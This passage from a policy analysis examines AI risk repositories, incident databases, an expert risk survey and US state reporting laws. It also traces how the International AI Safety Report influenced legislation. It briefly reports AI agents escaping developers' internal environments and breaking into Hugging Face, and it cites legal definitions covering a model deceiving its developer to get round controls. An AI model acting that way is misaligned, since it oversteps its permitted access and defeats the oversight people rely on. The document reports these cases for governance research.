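The EU has gone furthest in attaching consequences to its list. A developer that breaks its duties under the AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission was due to gain the power to impose these fines in August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether it changes what companies do. Companies still mostly set their own limits, and a developer that sets a generous one may rarely exceed it.

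## Public risk repositories and incident databases

Anyone can read and copy MIT's AI Risk Repository, whereas the UK government keeps its AI Risk Register private. The repository doesn't list likelihoods, impacts or owners, so it can help officials notice risks they have missed but not decide which to address first. Incident databases are also public, but most of their cases come from the press, so nobody can use them to work out how often AI causes harm.

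### How MIT builds the repository

The MIT team takes its risks from classifications that other people have published. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, began in April 2024 by searching Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven websites that host papers before peer review. They included only documents in English that proposed their own broad classification of AI risks, and left out those about a single kind of risk, industry or product.

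The searches, reference lists and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 documents. Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from its users' decisions and moves promising documents to the top of the list. They stopped after 50 irrelevant documents in a row, provided some other conditions were also met, and never looked at 9,343 of the documents. Stopping early saved a lot of work, but it relies on the program ranking the documents well. The researchers tested the ranking with four important papers, and a fault left one of them several thousand places down the list. They switched to a second model, which found it almost immediately.

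Of the 43 documents that qualified, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and 9 from experts. The team copied each risk word for word into a spreadsheet, with the page number, so readers can check an entry against its source.

Researchers then coded the risks with two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy covers who or what causes a risk, whether they intend it, and whether it arises before or after an AI system's release. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. For each taxonomy, the team took a published scheme and revised it until it fitted the entries. The domain taxonomy began as a 2022 classification of language model risks into six areas. Many entries about unsafe or unreliable AI fitted none of the six, so the team added a seventh.

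One person coded each risk and discussed doubtful cases with colleagues. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders would classify the risks in the same way.

#### One entry in both taxonomies

One entry concerns the software tools that programmers use to build large language models (LLMs). According to its source, this toolchain "is complex and could bring threats to the developed LLM". An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), uses this entry to illustrate the "other" category for entity. The remaining codes in the table follow from the team's definitions.

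| Question | Choices | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human, AI, other | Other | The source blames the toolchain and names nobody who might exploit it |
| Intent | Intentional, unintentional, other | Other | The source does not say whether anyone means to cause harm |
| Timing | Before deployment, after deployment, other | Other | Programmers use the tools before release, but the harm could come later |
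| Domain | Seven domains | Privacy and security | The threat is to the security of an AI system |
| Subdomain | 24 subdomains | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | The definition mentions software development toolchains |

The entry fits easily into a domain, but its causal codes are almost uninformative because coders record only what the source states. If the source had described a criminal hiding malicious code in the tools before a model's release, the codes would have been "human", "intentional" and "pre-deployment". A developer who filtered the repository for pre-deployment risks would find that version but miss the actual entry, although both call for the same precautions.

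#### Growth since 2024

The table combines totals from Slattery and colleagues with the additions listed in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

| Version | Released | Frameworks | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 56 | About 1,070 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 65 | 1,612 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 74 | 1,725 |

The March 2026 journal article describes version 4. The increase came mostly from the team finding more frameworks, not from AI becoming more dangerous. For example, one framework added in December 2025 was a 2023 UK government paper on frontier AI. The team announced about 200 new risk categories in that update, but the published totals differ by only 113.

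New frameworks may be getting harder to find. Half of the 44 documents that people recommended up to March 2025 met the criteria, compared with 9 of the next 78. The team plans to review suggestions twice a year, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's home page still lists 74 frameworks, so the repository seems to contain nothing published in 2026. Slattery and colleagues say that maintaining it depends on continued institutional support, and promise to state on the website if it becomes a static archive.

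### What the frameworks mention most and least

The frameworks attribute 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to people, and the rest are unclear or involve both. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35%. Most of the risks (62%) arise after deployment, and only 13% arise before it. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents got out of two developers' internal environments, suggest that the period before release deserves more attention.

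The figures for each domain come from version 3.

| Domain | Share of risks | Share of frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% |
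| Misinformation | 4% | 46% |

The gaps are wider among the subdomains. In version 4, only 7% of frameworks cover multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, and 3% cover the welfare and rights of AI systems. The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20.

An official who used one typical framework as a checklist would overlook two thirds of the subdomains, which is the best argument for having a repository. The department in the earlier example, which uses AI to sort benefit claimants' letters, could go through all 24 subdomains in an afternoon and might notice that its model reads some groups' handwriting less accurately than others'.

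### What the repository cannot show

The repository's counts reflect how often authors mention a risk and how finely they divide a subject, not how likely the risk is. In version 3, exposure to toxic content makes up 8% of the risks, while competition between developers, which may lead them to release unsafe systems, makes up 1%.

Many entries also overlap. The frameworks include three papers led by Laura Weidinger, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, which revise much the same taxonomy, so one risk can appear three times. The team files each risk under only one subdomain, even if it fits several. For example, AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious use, so the totals for both depend on the coder's choice.

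The sources probably share some blind spots. Of the 65 documents in version 3, 46 had a corresponding author in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. The most common method was a review of existing literature, so many authors were partly repeating each other, and 25 documents barely explained their method. Any risk that all these authors overlooked will be missing from the repository, however carefully the team codes the documents. The repository also excludes documents on a single industry, so it may omit dangers that only specialists know about, for example in medicine.

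Some of the agreement between sources is circular. The repository includes the 2025 International AI Safety Report among its frameworks, and the report cites the repository. A minister who found the same risk in both might think two groups had identified it independently.

### The expert ranking of June 2026

The MIT team has since tried to find out which risks matter most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, a structured way to collect expert judgments while keeping the answers anonymous. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

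For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this once assuming no additional measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

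These are the five risks with the highest average severity, together with their share of the entries in version 3.

| Risk | Share of entries | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 4% | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 5% | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 4% | 18.0% | 11% |
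| False or misleading information | 3% | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The five make up only 17% of the entries, which confirms that how often a risk is mentioned is a poor guide to how much experts fear it. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new measures are taken. They put none of the 24 below 5% even if pragmatic measures are taken.

#### How far to trust the numbers

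The probabilities are hard to interpret because the definition of catastrophe covers very different amounts of harm. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths at least a hundred times as bad as a loss of $100 billion. An expert who expected an expensive wave of fraud and one who expected a pandemic could give the same probability. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent.

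The estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than most experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows for a tenfold difference. A 2% and a 20% chance of catastrophe would both justify precautions, but not necessarily the same ones.

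The order of the risks is also uncertain. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and because they rated only risks in their own fields, a risk could rank higher because the people who study it are more pessimistic. The confidence intervals for the first and last risks in the table overlap slightly. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, cyberattacks and weapons came first with 27%, but neither competitive dynamics nor false information made the top five.

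Officials could not easily copy these results into a risk matrix. All 24 estimates would fall in the UK National Risk Register's 5–25% likelihood band, so every risk would get the same likelihood score.

The ranking may also undervalue some kinds of harm. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. Experts rated severity across ten areas of harm, such as deaths, financial losses and privacy, but none specifically covered loneliness or dependence.

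For most risks, experts in the survey also assigned the most responsibility for acting to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and considered users and the public most vulnerable. This is the closest the MIT project comes to naming risk owners, but "governments and regulators" is much too broad an owner for a register.

Despite these problems, the survey is a better basis than entry counts for setting priorities. Its funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, reviewed the design but did not influence the analysis. The team published the data, so officials can examine the spread of answers themselves.

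### Mitigations, laws and the Navigator

The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also collected possible responses to the risks. *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* describes its database of 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks, sorted into 4 categories and 23 subcategories. Examples include protection for whistleblowers, outside audits, emergency shutdown procedures and releasing a model to a few users first.

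Like the risk list, the mitigation list records what authors have proposed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells AI assistants that read its website to separate mitigations from evidence about whether those mitigations work, which is also good advice for human readers.

A third dataset covers more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents from an archive kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Language models classify each document by the risks, industries and organisations it covers. In the pilot, CSET and the MIT team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, a small sample for a dataset of this size. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a fuller validation is under way, and most of the documents come from the United States. An official elsewhere could therefore wrongly conclude that no law covers a risk when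 the archive is just missing that law.

*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that brings these datasets together. A user who picks a subdomain sees the published risks, known incidents and relevant laws on one page. Readers have to work out the connections themselves, so Michaels and colleagues call this approach "co-location rather than synthesis". They were still exploring how to link each risk to the measures that could reduce it. Without those links, an official can look up emotional dependence on chatbots but has to search separately for a response.

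### How incident databases choose their cases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020 and run by a non-profit group, relies on people to submit reports, most of them news articles. Editors decide which reports qualify. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The editors record allegations without ruling on whether they are true. That is reasonable, since they cannot investigate every case, but an entry is therefore not proof that AI caused the harm.

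Editors also need rules for counting incidents. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to ten thousand people, the database could record one incident or ten thousand. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed recording similar failures of the same system as "variants" of one incident, and keeping a separate list of "issues", cases where AI could cause harm but no harmful event is known.

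The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies much more on software, which scans news from around the world, groups articles about the same event and classifies the results. It separates incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The monitor can cover far more news than human editors could read, but software is more likely than an editor to misunderstand an article or count one event twice.

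The cases are hard to code with either method. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues conclude in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some uncertainty about an incident's cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable. News articles seldom identify the model involved or explain why it failed.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 cases from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. The team spot-checks the results but has not completed a systematic validation, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* A language model will usually give a severity rating when asked, even if the article about the incident contains too little information to support one.

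### Why counts of incidents are not rates

The number of incidents in a press-based database depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm, and how much of that harm journalists report. The figures below are invented.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Harms per million uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that the press reports | 10% | 20% |
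| Incidents in the database | 100 | 300 |

The database shows three times as many incidents, although AI has become twice as safe per use and total harm has risen by only 50%. A minister who saw just the bottom row could not tell which of these changes had happened.

Aviation safety experts can avoid this problem because they know how far people fly. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. AI has no public equivalent of passenger miles. Developers know how many conversations their chatbots have, but to provide one they would have to publish those numbers by type of use, because a million requests for recipes carry less risk than a million requests for medical advice.

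Raw incident counts can be misleading. In the earlier version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues wrote that the AI Incident Database included over 3,000 cases of harm or near harm, but the MIT tracker later classified 1,600 incidents from it. The larger figure was probably the number of reports, since several articles often describe the same incident.

Incident databases are good at showing that something can happen. One well-documented case of an AI agent breaking into a company's systems disproves the claim that this is impossible. Officials can also use real cases to write more realistic scenarios for their risk registers. But these databases tend to miss slow harms such as job losses, so a lack of cases is no reassurance about them.

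### What reporting laws may add

Two US states are creating a source of incident data that does not depend on the press. Since January 2026, California's law SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also submit reports.

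New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

These laws could reveal incidents that no journalist knows about. They also make an absence of reports more informative. A press-based database may have no case of a certain kind because nobody noticed one, but if developers are legally required to report such incidents and none does, either they knew of none or somebody broke the law.

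The laws cover only a narrow range of incidents, however. California's definition includes:

- theft of a model or tampering with it that leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

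A chatbot giving a teenager harmful advice would normally fall outside this list. It is unclear whether the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would qualify. Nobody was hurt, so it would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much danger that revealed.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | California's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Submissions, mostly news articles | News articles that software collects | Developers and members of the public |
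| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm, with hazards listed separately | A few kinds of severe incident |
| Who first decides whether a case counts | Editors | Software | Whoever submits the report |
| What the public sees | Individual cases | Individual cases | A yearly summary |

California keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Researchers won't be able to match those totals to cases in public databases, so they may count some incidents twice. They also won't be able to calculate incident rates unless the state collects data on how much people use each model. A useful compromise would be to publish a short description of each incident once the developer has fixed the problem, without naming the developer if necessary.

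### What a shared register would need

Governments, companies and researchers could pool their lists of risks and incidents, but they would first need to agree on some technical rules. Existing projects have already run into problems because they lack such rules.

#### Common identifiers

A computer needs a shared number to recognise that differently worded entries in two databases describe the same incident. *Why We Need to Know More*, a comparison of three incident databases from 2022, shows that two of them used separate numbering systems. Dates were of little help in matching cases, because one database recorded an incident's start and end dates while the other two recorded only the year.

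Computer security had the same problem in the 1990s. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system has given each publicly known software flaw a unique number, which companies and governments around the world use. A similar system for AI would need separate numbers for risks and incidents, because one risk can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several risks.

#### Mappings between taxonomies

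Organisations will probably never agree on one set of categories, because they have different purposes, but they can publish tables that translate between their different sets. The AI Incident Database, for example, shows how its incidents fit into MIT's taxonomy.

Translating between risk taxonomies often loses information. The table below matches the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice to the MIT subdomains with the closest definitions.

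| EU code of practice | Closest MIT subdomains |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | Disinformation and influence at scale; fraud and targeted manipulation |

MIT's repository combines cyber and weapons risks in one subdomain, so an EU official who wanted to count them separately would have to go back to the individual entries.

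Severity levels also need translating, because "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law, more than 1,000 deaths in the UK's National Risk Register and more than a million in the MIT survey. A shared register should therefore record the estimated number of deaths or the financial loss, so that users can apply their own labels.

#### Version control

Taxonomies change, so every record should show which version its coder used. In the journal article, MIT's subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 covers fraud, but the project's website reverses the two numbers. A government that stored only the number "4.2" could file a warning about biological weapons under fraud.

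The AI Incident Database's description of the MIT taxonomy still gives 23 subdomains, although MIT now has 24. When a category is added, somebody has to recheck the older cases, or the records will seem to show that the problem is new. The simplest precaution is never to reuse a category number, and to keep old versions available with a dated list of changes.

#### Confidential entries

Governments will not share a register if they have to reveal every weakness in it. The numbering system for software flaws offers a partial solution. A company can reserve a number for a flaw before it publishes any details, so others can refer to the flaw while the company works on a fix.

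An AI register could do the same for a risk or incident. The participants would need to agree on who can read the private details, who can pass them on, and when they become public. A review date for each confidential entry would help, because otherwise officials could keep the entry secret indefinitely by doing nothing. The participants would also need to limit what others could infer from the public part. If only one company sells a product, for example, describing the product could identify the company even if its name is left out.

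It makes sense to start with identifiers and version control because they are cheap and uncontroversial. Agreement on confidential entries will probably take much longer, since governments would have to trust each other with information that some of them do not share with their own parliaments.

### Official use so far

Officials know about the MIT project. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page lists talks at NIST, the US standards institute, and at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. NIST also hosts the Initiative's slides on managing AI incidents. The Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts from the UK and Korean AI safety institutes took part in the survey.

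The clearest example of practical use comes from Credo AI, a company that sells software for managing AI risks. It used the repository and the mitigation taxonomy as a starting point for its own framework of more than 100 controls. There seems to be no comparable public example of a government changing a rule, a budget or a risk register because of something in the repository.

Such cases may exist unrecorded, since an official who uses a free spreadsheet as a checklist has no reason to announce it. The use of incident databases may also go unrecorded. Peter Vartarian, a researcher who works with the MIT team, is leading what the project calls the first study of how people across the field use these databases.

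## Whether the reports and registers change policy decisions

The International AI Safety Report has most clearly influenced legislation in California, though indirectly. In 2025 the state's expert advisers based their account of AI risks on the report, and legislators then based a law on the advisers' work. No government seems to have announced that it made or dropped a decision because of an international AI report or a risk register. They may still have influence, since research in any field rarely changes decisions so directly.

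### What would count as influence

The American sociologist Carol Weiss studied how officials use research, and found that they seldom take a study's result and act on it. Weiss's work, and later research that builds on it, distinguishes three main uses:

- to settle a decision, as when a minister buys one vaccine instead of another because it did better in a trial;
- to change how people understand a problem, as when officials came to see lead in petrol as a danger to children's health;
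- to justify a decision already taken, as when a politician announces a bill and then looks for a report that supports it.

A citation could indicate any of these. Dates help to tell them apart, because a report cannot have settled a decision made before it was published. Wording also helps, since officials who copy a report's categories have at least read it. It is hardest to judge whether officials would have made the same decision without the report.

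David Cash and colleagues, in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), found that the influence of research depends on whether it is relevant to a choice somebody faces, scientifically credible, and legitimate, which means that the people affected think the process treated their interests and views fairly. Improving one quality can damage another. If governments can edit a report's text, for example, they are more likely to accept it as legitimate, but scientists may trust it less.

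The usual example of a report that influenced policy is the 1990 first report of the IPCC, the climate panel. According to Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, it gave governments the shared knowledge they needed to negotiate the 1992 UN climate convention. But governments were already thinking about a convention in 1988, when the UN asked the panel to suggest elements for a possible one, so the report probably did more to shape the treaty than to cause it.

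The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 was much less successful. It was credible because more than a thousand scientists contributed. However, the UN Environment Programme had organised it without a request from the countries that had joined the new biodiversity convention, and those countries made little use of it.

Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report and nominated people to comment on it, but nobody was waiting to use it to negotiate a treaty. Even the IPCC had no formal role in checking countries' progress until the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which governments use its reports in a review every five years. No AI agreement contains a similar provision.

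### What the policy documents cite

The table covers the main documents and meetings from 2024 to 2026. Its last column is a judgement.

| Document or meeting | What it draws on | Purpose | Same outcome without an international report or register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | No known use of the report | None | Yes |
| California's policy report, June 2025 | International AI Safety Report | To describe the risks and the strength of the evidence | Similar advice, with a different account of the risks |
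| EU code of practice, July 2025 | "International approaches"; incident databases | To choose which risks developers must assess; to find incidents | Probably |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | California's policy report | To set the law's aims and main tools | Probably |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | International AI Safety Report, in press releases | To argue for the bill | Almost certainly |
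| UK policy papers and answers, 2024–2026 | AI Risk Register | To show that officials are monitoring the risks | Impossible to tell, because the register is secret |
| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | UN panel's report | To give governments a common starting point | The meeting would have happened, with a narrower discussion |

#### The EU code of practice

Developers who sign the EU's code must always assess the risks of weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that they chose these four partly by "taking into account international approaches". None of the code's ten commitments names the International AI Safety Report.

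The phrase about international approaches comes from the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies follow. An introductory passage of the Act mentions weapons, cyberattacks, problems of control and disinformation. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before Bengio's team published its interim report, so the EU would almost certainly have chosen much the same risks without the report.

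The two projects also share people. Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's 2025 edition, was a vice-chair of the same group. Both would probably have brought the same views to the code even if the report had never existed, which makes it very hard to separate the report's influence from theirs.

Incident databases have a small but definite role in the code. Samwald and colleagues list them among the sources that developers should review for signs of serious incidents, along with police reports, news and social media. Developers can also express their risk estimates as a score or a risk matrix. The code does not require developers to use any particular database or register.

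#### California

In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. He objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. He then asked three experts to lead a working group on how the state should regulate the most capable models. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-written the 2023 proposal for an international panel on AI safety.

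The group's advice appeared in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, write that they "build directly upon" the International AI Safety Report. They took three things from it:

- its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks;
- its distinction between harms with clear evidence, such as scams, and those with growing but uncertain evidence, such as biological attacks;
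- the evidence dilemma, which they quote at length.

They then drew policy conclusions, which Bengio's team is not allowed to do. They argued that because the evidence is thin, the state should consider rules that would produce more of it, such as requiring companies to publish information, protecting outside researchers who test models, and collecting reports of harm. A report that makes no recommendations needs intermediaries like these before it can affect a law.

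Legislators followed much of this advice in SB 53. In the text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), at least five of the opening findings closely follow the advisers' key principles, and one repeats part of a principle word for word. According to another California State Assembly analysis, the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations".

The wording of the risks can be followed from one document to the next.

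| Document | Less certain risks that it lists together |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control |
| California's policy report, June 2025 | The same four |
| SB 53, September 2025 | AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, loss of control |

The topic of jobs disappeared at the last step, which is not surprising because the advisers had already excluded the future of work from the scope of their report.

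The advisers named three key ways to make AI companies more transparent: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and information for the public. Legislators repeated the sentence almost exactly but left out the evaluations, which is a more important omission than the first. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Legislators evidently used the advice that suited a bill they could pass.

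The dates suggest that California would have legislated anyway. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) dates from 7 January 2025, about three weeks before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. The bill was then only a statement of intent, which said that the eventual law might include the working group's findings. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had also sponsored the vetoed bill. A press release from Wiener's office presented SB 53 as turning companies' existing voluntary commitments into law, so those commitments are another source for its contents.

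Without the international report, the advisers would have had to write their own summary of the risks. They were capable of this, and the law would probably have required much the same things. The report mainly contributed a ready-made description of the problem with the authority of 96 experts and 30 countries. In Weiss's terms, it affected how people understood the problem more than what they decided.

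Later reports could still influence SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. This somewhat resembles the review under the Paris Agreement, but it is weaker. The law does not name a report that the department must use, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only legislators can adopt the changes. Earlier drafts would have let the state's attorney general make them.

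#### New York

Supporters of New York's RAISE Act used the international report to argue for their bill. Two New York State Senate press releases use the same quotation from the report's list of less certain risks, presenting it as a warning about what "near-future AI systems may result in". The quotation omits the disagreement among experts, some of whom thought such harms were decades away.

The legislators clearly used research to justify a decision here, since they had already written the bill. The citation may have won over some colleagues, but the final law draws more on California's approach than on the report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it substantially, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul described the result as building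 on California's framework, in a statement quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

The report may have reached New York both through press releases and through California's law. The law probably mattered more, because Hochul wanted a single standard for both states.

The law also sets up an office, funded by fees on developers, that must publish an annual report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Because the office also enforces the law, it will have much more obvious uses for its findings than an international panel has.

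#### The United Kingdom

British ministers have cited the AI Risk Register mainly to reassure people that the government is watching the risks. The policy paper of February 2024 described the register as one of the ways the government monitors AI. Two years later, Dan Jarvis referred to it when an MP asked about loss of control over AI. Neither Jarvis nor the paper identified a decision that resulted from an entry in the register.

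Although the UK commissioned the International AI Safety Report and houses its secretariat, the report almost certainly did not change the government's July 2026 decision to impose breaks in children's use of chatbots. Ministers relied heavily on responses to their consultation, and Bengio's team had described the evidence on AI companions as mixed.

#### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

Bengio's team finished the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the organisers did not invite him to present it in the official programme. He discussed it at side events instead, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. France had renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and wanted to focus on AI's benefits and wider access to it.

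Sixty-two countries, the African Union and the EU signed the final declaration. Bruun and colleagues list its six priorities. Safety appears in only one, alongside qualities such as "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". Their summary of the declaration does not mention the report. Some campaigners were disappointed enough to urge governments not to sign. Others welcomed the change because it left more time to discuss bias and energy use.

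The New Delhi summit a year later was called the AI Impact Summit. Bengio's team again published just beforehand, and leaders again planned a statement on how to handle AI. But the summits had moved away from AI safety, the subject the UK had started them to address. The report was as credible as when ministers announced it at the first summit in 2023, but less relevant to the people organising the meetings.

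#### The Geneva dialogue and China

The UN panel's report had a better reception at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The panel's co-chairs presented it to governments in a full session, and declined to make recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The best account of the results is *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which summarises a private discussion among officials and experts later that month. Some participants said the panel's report had extended the UN's discussion beyond helping countries build AI capacity to include safety and security. This was a change for governments, which had ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the meeting. Most other groups had put safety first. Other participants found the talks abstract. The summary mentions no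 decision that governments made because of the report.

Participants also said that the international safety reports' three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law and guide work on tracking risks there. If so, the reports have had an important influence in the country with the second-largest AI industry. But the remarks are anonymous, and the summary does not name the law. The categories are also fairly obvious, so Chinese officials could have thought of similar ones themselves. Participants in the same discussion credited both California's report and the international report with influencing SB 53. The text of the law directly supports the claim about California's report, but it supports the claim about the international report only through the advisers' work.

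### The United States

#### From support to refusal

The US government backed the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio's team wrote it while Joe Biden was president and published it days after Donald Trump took office in January 2025.

The new administration took a different approach. At the Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States declined to sign the declaration. (The UK also declined, citing national security and concerns about global governance.) In a plan published in July, the White House criticised international efforts for promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct. In September, US officials rejected the UN's Global Dialogue in a Security Council debate and stayed away from its launch the next day. According to Bruun and colleagues, the officials argued that centralised control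 would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments.

Bengio has said that US officials still commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but they declined to support the final version. Nobody has publicly explained why. The officials may have disliked something in the text, but a refusal on principle seems more likely, because the administration had withdrawn from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement only weeks earlier. It also opposed the appointment of the UN panel's members that February, although two of them are Americans.

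Later the same month, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he also complained that the UN dialogue and similar forums maintained "a general atmosphere of fear", and that a focus on "speculative risks" protected established companies from competition.

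The United States has since softened its position slightly. In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. In July the United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to speak at the Geneva dialogue it had rejected ten months earlier. She emphasised economic growth and AI adoption.

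The reports avoid making recommendations, but this has not protected them from this hostility. Kratsios objected to the focus on risks as well as to regulation, and a report on AI safety can hardly avoid discussing risks. More neutral wording would therefore probably not win back US support.

#### Whether the reports can matter without it

The loss is serious because most of the leading developers are American. The US government can demand information from them that Bengio's team can only request, and it can act on a finding faster than anyone else. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most powerful models before release. If federal officials distrust the report, they are unlikely to use it when deciding what to look for in those models.

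However, the US federal government is not the only government that regulates American AI companies. California's law covers companies based there, and the EU's rules apply to any developer that sells its models in Europe. By January 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the EU's code. A report that changes what California or the EU requires can therefore affect American models even if no one in the White House reads it.

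This route is less secure than federal support. American politicians are debating whether federal law should override state laws on AI, and US officials have pressed the EU not to regulate further. Congress could remove most of the report's influence on US law by replacing the state laws with a weaker national one.

Hughes reports that only about 40 of the climate panel's 195 member governments actively take part in its decisions, so formal membership is a poor guide to who uses a report. The United States may use the AI safety report without formally backing it. Its officials who commented on the 2026 drafts had at least read them, and the report covers all three of Helberg's subjects for cooperation.

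On balance, the report can matter without US support, but mainly by informing rules that others apply to American companies. It is much less likely to lead to an international agreement, because one without the United States would leave out most of the companies that build frontier AI.

### Incidents, companies and lobbying

#### Incidents

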